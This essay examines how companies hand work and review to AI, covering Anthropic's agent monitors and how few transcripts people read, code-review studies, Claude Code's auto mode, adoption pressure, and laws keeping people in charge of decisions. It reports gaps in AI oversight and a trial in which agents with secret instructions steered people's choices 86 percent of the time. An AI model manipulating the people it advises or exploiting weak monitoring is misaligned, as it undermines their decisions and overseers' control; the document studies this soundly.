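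One outside check comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI, mainly because AI was helping researchers. It judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. This fits Anthropic's account that AI collaborates a lot but does not work fully autonomously. But readers can't check METR's reasoning, because most of the decisive evidence was redacted, as Pistillo and colleagues point out.

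### One transcript in a million

Anthropic runs two automated checks on its agents. The first examines every action before the agent carries it out. Mint reports that this check blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions that Anthropic analyzed from August. The second examines transcripts, the records of what agents have done, and flags about 100,000 a week as possibly harmful. Other AI systems then filter and summarize the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50.

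Anthropic did not publish the total number of transcripts, but Business Today reports that the second check flags one or two in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues work out the total from these numbers. If the check flags one in 1,000, then 100,000 flags imply 100 million transcripts a week. If it flags two in 1,000, the total is 50 million. People therefore read between one in 2 million and one in 1 million transcripts.

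This rate covers only the safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An engineer who reads a program she asked an agent to write has reviewed the agent's work, but her reading doesn't count among the 50. Pistillo and colleagues sometimes describe the rate too broadly, as the share of agent activity that people review. Many of the transcripts must be short. About 30,000 agents were working on the platform at any one time, so if they ran around the clock, each transcript would cover an average of three to six minutes.

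OpenAI's published figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding transcripts went on for further review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's rate, but the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful. OpenAI published its figures in March 2026, about five months before the period Anthropic's figures cover, and the two companies may not count the same things.

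People could not read all 50 million transcripts, which would take more than 200,000 full-time readers at ten minutes per transcript. Reading only the 100,000 flagged transcripts would take about 420. Anthropic could hire that many people. It has chosen instead to have AI handle most of the flags, either because of the cost or because it thinks the extra reading would find little.

The choice may be sensible. Suppose that 20 of 100 million transcripts in a week record a serious problem. If people read 50 at random, they have about one chance in 100,000 of seeing any of the 20. If the AI filter chooses the 50 and includes 18 of the 20, they see 90 percent. But if there are 2,000 serious problems, even a perfect filter can show people only 50 of them, or 2.5 percent. So whether 50 is enough depends on how good the filter is and how many serious problems there are.

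People could detect a very bad filter by reading a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag, but this couldn't prove that a filter was good. If they read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 had a problem. Among 100 million transcripts, there could still be nearly 100,000 with problems. A better test is to plant problems, as one could plant errors to measure how many a radiologist catches. If the filter passes 90 percent of the planted problems to a reviewer and she recognizes 80 percent of those, together they catch 72 percent.

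Pistillo and colleagues propose a test of this kind and cite precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see how many the staff notice, and clinical laboratories have to analyze samples whose contents the regulator already knows. Apollo has tested the automated monitors at both AI companies, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind them. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its summaries or its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. So oversight may be working despite the low review rate, but the companies haven't shown that it is.

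Human reviewers may also be too few in an emergency. If one incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, reviewers who together read 50 a week would need 100 weeks. They could surely work faster for a while, but probably not the hundred times faster needed to finish in a week.

### A company that set out to double its output

In ordinary code review, a colleague reads each change to a program and looks for mistakes before the change takes effect. Developers submit each set of changes as a pull request, which is a request to merge them into the program, and the reviewer decides whether to approve it.

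*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a software company that sells a customer-support platform to businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. No employee of the company took part in the analysis.

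Developers began using AI at different times, so the researchers could estimate its effect. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after she started, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This accounts for lasting differences between developers and anything that affected the whole company at once. The estimate could still be wrong if developers started using AI in the same month that they decided to work differently for some other reason.

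The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. Output hardly changed when the company issued the order. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when she started using AI and kept rising as she used it more. After allowing for company-wide trends, He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026 AI had made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase.

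The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more active developers. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. At least one person reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. People wrote comments on about 21 percent, down from about 39 percent. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes without a person.

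People reviewed more than before, although these percentages make it look as if they reviewed less. The table below applies the percentages to a company that goes from 100 pull requests to 310.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

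Reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but most of the extra output was approved without comment or got no human review. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines. The median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. This suggests that reviewers had less attention to give each change, although a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say.

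The decline in human review affected code written by people as well as code written by AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labeled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. They also received slightly more comments and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review. Reviewers seem to have reviewed less because they were short of time, not because they trusted AI's code more than their colleagues'.

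Less human review did not visibly lower quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, so reviewers, human or automated, did not start approving everything. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change that caused trouble, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

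This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But reverts and quick fixes miss faults that take longer than a few weeks to appear, and they don't measure whether anyone still understands the code. Developers also had more failed changes to undo. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, and the share of pull requests reverted fell only because pull requests rose 1.8 times. He and his colleagues regard the company as an unusually favorable case, with new code, generous budgets and managers who wanted AI to succeed.

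Public software projects show a less uniform change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code review in AI projects at 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a minority of very active contributors probably accounts for it. The rate was lowest, under 30 percent, for "fleet operators", contributors who appear to run many agents at once. But people reviewed only about half of this group's pull requests even before coding agents came into use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

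*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of public projects, finds that most pull requests made by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with no ownership of the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A careful project would do the opposite, unless these contributors were mostly making small, safe changes. Together, these studies suggest that human review depends a good deal on who submits the work and how much of it there is, not only on whether AI wrote it.

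### From approving each action to watching

A reviewer in a company sees finished changes. A person working with an agent can also approve each step before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a 2026 study of millions of interactions, includes data on how people use this option in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, users had to approve each action by default but could switch to automatic approval.

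New users let Claude Code act without approval throughout about 20 percent of their sessions, according to The Decoder. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions.

These changes fit a move from being in the loop, where users approve each action, to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and step in when needed. A user who approves each action can stop a mistake by refusing, so she has little need to interrupt. If she lets the agent act, interrupting is her main way of correcting it. The higher interruption rate shows that some experienced users were still paying attention, but the study did not measure missed mistakes, so it can't show whether they caught as many as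 they would have by approving each action.

Automatic approval may have increased with experience partly because people who distrusted the agent gave up long before their 750th session, leaving users who were more trusting from the start. The median stretch of work between a user's messages was about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch easily. Only the longest stretches grew much, from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch an agent for that long.

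Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several of its subscription plans. In this mode, the agent can proceed without asking the user each time, and an automated check blocks actions it classifies as too risky. Anthropic explains in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approved 97 percent of the requests anyway and that manual review can become a habit. It also reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested.

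An approval rate of 97 percent does not prove that users are approving requests without checking them. If five in every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a user who refuses 30 of the 1,000 may have caught all five or none. Anthropic accepts that most requests were probably for safe, routine commands. Because Anthropic sells the product, an independent test of auto mode would be more convincing than its own.

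The new default matters because many people never change their settings. Users must now opt in to approving actions themselves, where previously they had to opt out. They are still the principals, but Anthropic has made the initial choice about who judges each action.

### Deciding what to do

Pistillo and colleagues divide decisions at AI companies into setting direction, such as choosing which research questions to pursue, and authorizing steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as releasing a model. They find that companies have handed less of this decision-making to AI than they have of work or review. People still set the general direction, and senior staff, executives and safety committees still make the main decisions on whether to go ahead.

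In their summary, they go further and take the 26 percent of work that Claude leads to mean that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and decisions about releasing models. Anthropic's scale doesn't support this, because a person still approves the output at AL4, and an AI could lead a quarter of all tasks without deciding on any release.

However, work and decisions are hard to separate completely. An agent that carries out a task from a general request decides which files to change, which tests to run and when the result is good enough. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. According to gentic.news, Anthropic also compared the next steps that models and people chose in research sessions. The best model's step was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.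 Picking the next step is a smaller decision than choosing which problem to study, which Anthropic still thinks people do better.

People can also formally keep a decision while an AI agent shapes it. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which each participant worked with an agent that had secret instructions to favor one option, and participants chose that option 86 percent of the time. Measuring how much the agents changed their minds would also require knowing how often people choose it without an agent. Still, the result is a reason to check whether an executive who approves an AI's proposal has examined the alternatives.

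It is unclear which decisions the companies intend to keep for people. Anthropic has said it may require human approval for certain decisions as agents do more of its research, but it has not said which ones. Until a company names those decisions, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept to its limit on AI.

### Competition, convenience and cost

Pistillo and colleagues attribute the handover to strategic advantage and competition. AI companies have an unusual reason to fear falling behind, because better AI may help them build the next model. Anthropic has written that an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead. Relying on people may also slow the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

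But much of the evidence fits a simpler explanation, which is that people want to save time and effort whether or not they have rivals. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond. Without the wait, the same session would take a fifth of the time, and a company with no rivals would want that saving too. A hobbyist who turns on automatic approval has no competitors and may just be tired of approving each action. Anthropic also cites output when it promotes auto mode. Business customers who use it submit about 25 percent more pull requests, though they may have been more productive to begin with.

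The company that He and colleagues studied was responding to a target set by its own management. Rivalry may have prompted the target, but the researchers didn't examine the company's competitors. Reviewers ran short of time because output tripled, and a monopolist that tripled its output without hiring enough reviewers would have had the same problem.

To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare similar companies that face different levels of competition, or check whether a company cuts human review soon after a rival does. None of these studies does either. The cause matters because an agreement that all companies trust could restore review if they cut it only out of fear of their rivals. People who find review tedious or expensive would still have a reason to skip it, even with such an agreement.

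Other industries may not follow software either. Developers can run automated tests on a change within minutes and can often undo it if it fails. A bank can't test a loan decision that way, which gives it more reason to keep a person making the decision but also makes bad judgment harder to detect.

There is some evidence of delegation beyond programming. Claims Journal (2025) reports that 77 percent of companies' use of Claude through its developer interface followed patterns of automation, often with complete delegation of a task. The figure comes from Anthropic and covers companies that had connected Claude to their own software, often to automate something. It doesn't show what share of all companies' work AI does, or whether a person checked the results before they took effect. Researchers can learn why a manager dropped a review step only by asking her, not from usage records.

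## Surveys of adoption pressure and of people who opt out

In surveys about why companies use AI, many managers name their competitors. In Tech.co's "Impact of Technology on the Workplace" report, which surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives and managers at companies with more than ten employees, 58 percent of businesses that use AI attributed their adoption to "pressure from competitors". But the question was where the pressure to adopt AI came from, which assumes there was some. A manager who bought an AI tool because it sorted invoices well may have had no natural way to answer.

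Orgvue, a software company, surveyed firms in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. According to ITPro's *AI adoption projects keep failing*, more than half said they were deploying AI only because their competitors were. Taken literally, this means that half of firms expect no benefit of their own, which is hard to believe. ITPro's *Microsoft says fear of falling behind is driving an AI arms race* describes a survey in which 84 percent of UK organizations said they use AI for competitive advantage, which is a different motive from fear of falling behind. Companies that sell software gain when customers worry about their rivals, so these percentages deserve some suspicion.

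The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) used a better method. It asked euro area firms about their own use of AI and how widely their competitors had invested in it. After allowing for industry, country, size and age, the ECB found that a firm was about 1.9 percentage points more likely to use AI intensively when its competitors' investment rate was 10 points higher. If the relationship is linear, a rise in that rate from 20 to 80 percent would correspond to an increase of about 11 points in the likelihood of intensive use. The ECB calls this a peer pressure effect, but the pattern could also arise because the same AI suits every firm in a market, or because managers who use AI a lot assume that others do too.

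Some of the pressure falls on chief executives personally. Boston Consulting Group's *AI Radar 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,360 people. Half of the chief executives surveyed think their job depends on getting AI right in 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026). More than half of the other respondents think the chief executive or the board should resign if the company loses market share because of a weak AI strategy. If a chief executive expects to be blamed for holding back, but not for a failed project that every rival also tried, they have reason to adopt AI even if the company gains nothing.

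Fear of falling behind and confidence that AI will pay off don't always go together. BCG found that about three quarters of chief executives in India and Greater China were confident of a payoff, compared with 52 percent in the US and 44 percent in the UK. But Western chief executives were more likely to say they were investing to avoid falling behind or because they felt pressure. In the Philippines, 73 percent of chief executives told IBM that they invest in some technologies before fully understanding their value (The Manila Times, *PH firms rush AI spending over fear of falling behind*, 2026).

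Cutting costs seems to be a weaker motive for adopting AI than the formal models of competition assume. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) describes a survey by two US Federal Reserve banks and Duke University, which collected 748 responses from finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026. HR Dive reports that lowering costs, including labor costs, was among the executives' least important reasons for investing in AI. But executives may be reluctant to say in a survey that they want to replace their staff, and the same executives expected routine clerical jobs to decline.

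### Adoption without much profit

Most US firms do not use AI, which suggests that firms can survive without it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of US firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The share reached 22 percent in July. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37 percent used AI. Because large firms are more likely to use AI, the share of workers employed at firms that use it is higher than the share of firms that do. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the 18 percent of firms that used AI employed 32 percent of workers.

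The Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked only about "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so part of the apparent growth since then comes from the new wording.

Most firms without AI are probably not resisting pressure to adopt it. When the Bank of Canada (2026) analyzed 314 responses to a business survey, the most common reason for not adopting AI was that it wasn't useful for the firm's operations. A barber working without AI is not evidence about whether a bank could do the same. The Census figures also don't separate limited use from full use, so a bank that lets AI read pay slips and a bank that lets AI decide on loans both count as users.

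Financial results have lagged behind adoption. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among companies with revenue above 1 billion dollars, the share expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year. Among smaller companies, it stayed at 22 percent. Only 37 percent of respondents said that AI had added anything to their company's earnings before interest and taxes, compared with 39 percent the year before (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), a difference that could easily be chance. The 37 percent covers companies of all sizes, however, so the share could have risen among the large companies that expanded their use of agents.

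Firms that abstain from AI may lose out even if adopters' profits stay flat. In the layoff model, firms gain little when they all automate freely, but a firm that holds back alone does worse still. Adopters may also pass their savings on to customers as lower prices, which would leave them with little extra profit but still better off than a firm that abstained. None of these surveys tests whether abstainers lose, because none compares them with adopters in the same market.

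For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent of the firms reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, which counts against the idea that those who opt out of AI have already lost much. The average forecast for the next three years was a 1.4 percent rise in productivity.

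Even that small gain could matter to a company with thin margins. If its costs are 95 dollars for every 100 dollars of sales, cutting them by 1.4 percent raises profit from 5 dollars to about 6.33, or by more than a quarter. But forecasts about AI have a poor record so far. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had.

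McKinsey's most successful group was the roughly 6 percent of respondents who attributed at least 5 percent of their company's earnings to AI and called its value significant. Their companies were more likely than the rest to have decided how and when a person must check AI output. They were also more than three times as likely to be expanding their use of agents in most business functions. This gives some support to people who want to keep human review, because it suggests that a company can set rules for review and still use AI widely. But the group had only 92 members, and the results don't show that the rules caused the success. A company could also decide when review is needed and conclude that it seldom is.

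### Software that manages workers

Surveys about AI in general rarely cover which decisions it affects. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, came closer when it surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers about algorithmic management, meaning software that does some or all of a manager's tasks, such as setting schedules, tracking working time or penalizing poor performance. According to *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90 percent of US managers said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with 79 percent in four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. Not all of this software is AI, and some of it only collects data.

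European firms were more cautious about consequential decisions. On average, 69 percent had tools that instruct workers, but only 35 percent had tools that evaluate them. In the US, about 90 percent had each kind. Across all six countries, 23 percent of firms used software to reward good work, and 14 percent used it to punish poor work. European firms thus limited where they used software even though American firms had gone much further. Workplace laws and staff attitudes may each explain part of the difference. In every country except the US, staff resistance was the second most common reason managers gave for not having these tools, after cost.

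Managers who used the tools mostly liked them, and 60 percent thought their own decisions had improved. But 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, and 27 percent couldn't follow the software's logic. Managers who can't follow the logic may still sign off on decisions they can't judge. Their opinion that their decisions improved is also weak evidence, since the radiologists described earlier did no better on average with help from an AI that was more accurate than most of them.

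Nearly 90 percent of managers said their firms had some safeguard, such as guidelines or audits, and about two thirds said they consulted workers. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC), points out that these consultations were mainly with managers. A survey of workers might have produced a lower figure.

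### AI use that workers hide

Employers may not know how much AI their staff use, and a firm's answer to a survey depends on what the person answering knows. In the Bank of Canada's survey, 70 percent of respondents used AI at least some of the time in a typical work week, though more than half of the firms had no plans to adopt it or used it infrequently. Staff who use AI without their employer's knowledge are not necessarily breaking a rule, since many employers have none.

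Workers can have good reason to hide their use of AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, an online experiment published in 2026, 491 people could spend some of their own money to reduce the earnings of others who had done a task with or without a language model. On average, they destroyed 36 percent of the earnings of people who had relied on the model entirely. Colleagues can't cut each other's pay as easily, but they can think less of someone for using AI. Workers also have reason to hide their use if their employer bans AI.

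Suppose a bank forbids its loan officers to ask a chatbot whether to approve an application. An officer who is behind schedule photographs the file with her own phone, asks a chatbot anyway and rewrites its answer in her own words. The bank records the decision as made by a person. It has no record of the chatbot's answer, so it cannot test how often such answers are wrong, as it could if officers rubber-stamped recommendations from its own AI.

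Hidden use can also undermine a second check. If the bank sends difficult applications to two officers and both secretly ask the same chatbot, their agreement is weak evidence that the decision is right. Managers may also wrongly conclude that the ban doesn't put the bank at a disadvantage, because officers who secretly use AI keep up with those at a rival bank that allows it.

Asking officers to certify that they obey the rule would mostly identify the honest ones. Randomized response, a survey method, avoids this problem. Each officer tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answers truthfully whether she has used a forbidden chatbot. A "yes" therefore incriminates nobody. If 65 percent of 200 officers say yes, about 50 percent did so because of the coin. The other 15 percent come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30 percent of all officers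 have broken the rule. The coin adds a lot of noise, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 43 percent. The bank learns roughly how common rule-breaking is, but not whose decisions to check.

An approved chatbot that records how it is used might maintain the limit better than a ban. The bank could let officers use it to find figures in a file but block requests for a recommendation. Officers who want a recommendation could still use a chatbot on their phones, but those who only want help with reading would no longer need to.

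### A product that people would rather nobody had

People can also use a product openly while wishing it didn't exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) calls this a product market trap when people use the product because others do. The researchers asked more than 1,000 US college students how much money they would want to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had reason to answer honestly because their answers could determine whether they received a real offer. The table shows the average for current users.

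| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| Leaving when other participants on campus are asked to leave too | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus leaves | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The student spends the same four weeks without TikTok in the first and last rows. Leaving costs her 55 dollars if her friends stay, but is worth 24 dollars to her if they all leave. Other people's use therefore makes her 79 dollars worse off when she is off TikTok, a loss she can't avoid by quitting. Someone doing ordinary market research would record only the 55 dollars and conclude that she likes the product.

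The students' direct answers don't match these amounts very well. By the money measure, 60 percent of TikTok users would be better off if everyone left, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46 percent by the money measure and 57 percent by direct answer. Giving up an app for four weeks is also a smaller change than abolishing it. There is good evidence that many students are trapped, but the exact share is uncertain. Only 5 percent wanted a world without Maps, an app with no social component, so the students weren't simply hostile to technology.

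Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, looked for a similar trap in AI. In their two main experiments, 1,992 parents of teenagers stated how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth 60 dollars, for their child. Each parent gave an amount for each of four situations, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in the area used AI. The average amount was more than 60 percent higher when 80 percent of the other teenagers used AI than when 20 percent did.

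In the first experiment, the researchers told roughly half the parents about a study in which students who had learned with unrestricted AI later scored nearly 20 percent lower on a test without it. This changed what the parents believed about AI but hardly changed their offers. It also increased support for a ban, with 57 percent of these parents saying they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44 percent of the others.

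Bursztyn and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether parents took other teenagers' use as a sign that AI is good. Higher use by others had no significant effect on how parents rated the AI or on their support for a ban. Fear of a child falling behind fits these results better. When the researchers asked parents who wanted a ban why they let their own child use AI, the most common answer, given by about 20 percent, was this kind of pressure.

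The study has weaknesses. Parents saw all four situations together, which may have suggested that their offers should rise. The researchers also excluded about half of the people who started the main experiments because they failed a question about the payment rules. Pressure explains only part of the demand. Offers rose by 60 percent, so parents would already pay about five eighths of their highest offer when only 20 percent of other teenagers used AI. Most parents in the group without the warning did not want a ban.

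The parents believed the warning, and it made them want a rule for everyone, but they would still have bought the AI for their own child. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes people will limit AI voluntarily. The version published in PNAS, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, describes the result as a rat race.

### Students, job applicants and professionals

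Opting out of AI hurts a student most where teachers grade on a curve. If only the top 20 percent get the highest grade and AI improves everyone else's essays, a student who writes unaided can drop a grade without writing any worse. If the teacher grades against a fixed standard, her grade stays the same. Her practice at writing unaided would also help her on an exam without AI. A school can therefore remove much of the pressure to use AI by changing how it tests, without having to detect who used it at home.

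Job applicants compete for a limited number of places. Suppose AI cuts the time needed for an application from two hours to 20 minutes, so an applicant with 20 hours a week sends 60 applications instead of ten. If everyone does this, employers get six times as many applications for the same jobs, and each application has a sixth of its former chance. Applicants who use AI then have the same overall chance of an interview as before. Someone who still writes ten by hand has a sixth of her former chance, unless employers notice the extra care and value it.

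A professional can be in a better position to opt out because clients may care how she works. A translator who works without AI can advertise this and charge more, as long as some clients believe her and will pay for it. An employee usually has less choice. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the most successful companies in their study more often make AI use a factor in performance reviews. An employee there who prefers to work without AI may get a worse review even if her work is good.

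### How the Amish decide together

The Amish, a Christian group of around 400,000 people in North America, have limited their use of technology for more than a century while living among neighbors who don't. Many are allowed to ride in a hired car but not own one, or to use a telephone in a shared booth but not in the house. They judge a device mainly by what it would do to family and community life. Widespread car ownership, for example, would make it easy for them to live far from one another.

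Each Amish church district, typically 20 to 40 families, has its own largely unwritten rules, called the Ordnung. Twice a year, before communion, the baptized members meet to affirm the rules and settle disagreements. Ministers lead the discussion, and a serious dispute can delay communion. The rules change over time and may differ between neighboring districts. Some districts have tried a device for a while before accepting or forbidding it.

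The Amish rules hold for several reasons. Members promise at baptism, usually as young adults, to keep them. Neighbors can easily see a car or a power line, and a member who persistently breaks the rules faces exclusion and shunning. The group also removes much of the pressure that the college students felt, because an Amish teenager without a phone has friends who don't have one either. Most children of Amish parents choose to join the church.

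Many Amish businesses survive competition with outsiders who use whatever technology they like. Some sell furniture or food to customers who value how they make it. Others run workshop tools on compressed air instead of grid electricity. But the Amish rely on the surrounding society's hospitals and roads, so their example doesn't show that a whole country could live this way.

Their method would be harder to apply to AI. Neighbors can see a tractor in a field, but not whether someone used a chatbot to write a letter, so a community would probably have to restrict the phone or computer itself. That would also prevent uses that nobody objects to.

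Being Amish restricts members considerably. Their schooling normally ends after the eighth grade, which rules out most professions. The US Supreme Court allowed this practice in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* in 1972. A young Amish woman who wants to become a doctor would almost certainly have to leave the church. People who leave before baptism can usually stay in touch with their families, but parents may shun those who leave afterward.

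## Laws that reserve decisions for people

If the law makes every employer keep a person in charge of dismissals, no employer falls behind its local rivals by doing so. Several laws now try to keep people in charge of decisions about jobs, loans or health care, but their requirements differ. Some forbid software to decide alone, others require a capable overseer or a person who corroborates the output, and a few bar AI from a professional role.

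A dismissal shows how much the differences matter. Suppose a warehouse's software scores packers on how many items they scan per hour, and it recommends dismissing one who has scored below target for three weeks. The count is accurate, but she spent much of that time training new colleagues, which the scanner doesn't record. A manager would learn this in five minutes by asking her supervisor.

### A ban on decisions made solely by machine

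Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

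The warehouse could hardly rely on these exceptions. Managers can dismiss people without software, so automation isn't necessary, and a packer who fears for her job can't consent freely. A manager therefore has to decide. The word "solely" seems to let the warehouse get around this easily, by having the manager click "approve" on every recommendation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions.

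The CJEU disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that when a lender relies so heavily on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the applicant could not get a full explanation, because the agency would not owe her one and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

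In the loan office described at the start, Article 22 could therefore apply at the second step, when the AI only scores applicants and an officer still decides. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. A score that lenders often overrule might not count as a decision, and the judgment sets no percentage for how often lenders must follow a score for it to count.

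In the SCHUFA case, one company calculated the score and another acted on it, whereas the warehouse may do both. A Dutch case suggests that courts would still treat the decision as automated, despite the manager's click. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whom Uber had cut off after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

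To comply, the warehouse should give the manager the time and authority to reject a recommendation, and she should find out why the packer scanned so few items. As with the Claude Code users, her approval rate wouldn't show whether she investigates. An employer could disguise careless approval by telling managers to reject one recommendation in 20 at random.

The EU has a stricter rule for drivers and couriers who work through apps. Under a 2024 directive on platform work, a human must make any decision to end a worker's contract or close their account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

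### A capable overseer

The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in employment and lending. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the person overseeing such a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. She must also be able to override the output and halt the system with a stop button or something similar, as the version on activeMind.legal shows.

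Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that supplies the system. Under Article 26, an employer must tell workers before it starts using the system, and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

In the packer's case, the supplier would have to explain what the score leaves out, and the manager would have to be someone who understands the explanation and can reject the recommendation. These conditions would help her judge the recommendation well. But the two articles don't generally require her to examine each case before the output takes effect, so a person on the loop may be enough. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 22 of the GDPR requires the manager to decide about the packer, and the AI Act would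 require her to be competent.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. A manager with 90 seconds per case may know about the bias and still approve whatever the system recommends. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. It also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. An inspector could check that the manager attended a training course, but not whether she stayed alert while reviewing cases.

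None of this protects the packer yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules for employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The high-risk rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### A person who corroborates the output

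California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, deals specifically with discipline and dismissal. From 1 July 2027, its text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) sets two tiers of duties:

- An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

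In the second case, the employer must also give the employee a separate written notice when announcing the decision. In it, the employer must disclose that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output, and must name someone to contact. The employee can then ask for a description of her data that the system used.

The person who corroborates may use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files and interviews. The packer's scan log will confirm her low count, because the count came from it. Only other information, such as a talk with her supervisor, would show that she was training colleagues. The manager could say that the output was incomplete only if she knew that something was missing. An employer who checked only the log could follow the procedure and still dismiss the packer by mistake. The radiologists who counted the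 same shadow twice made a similar error.

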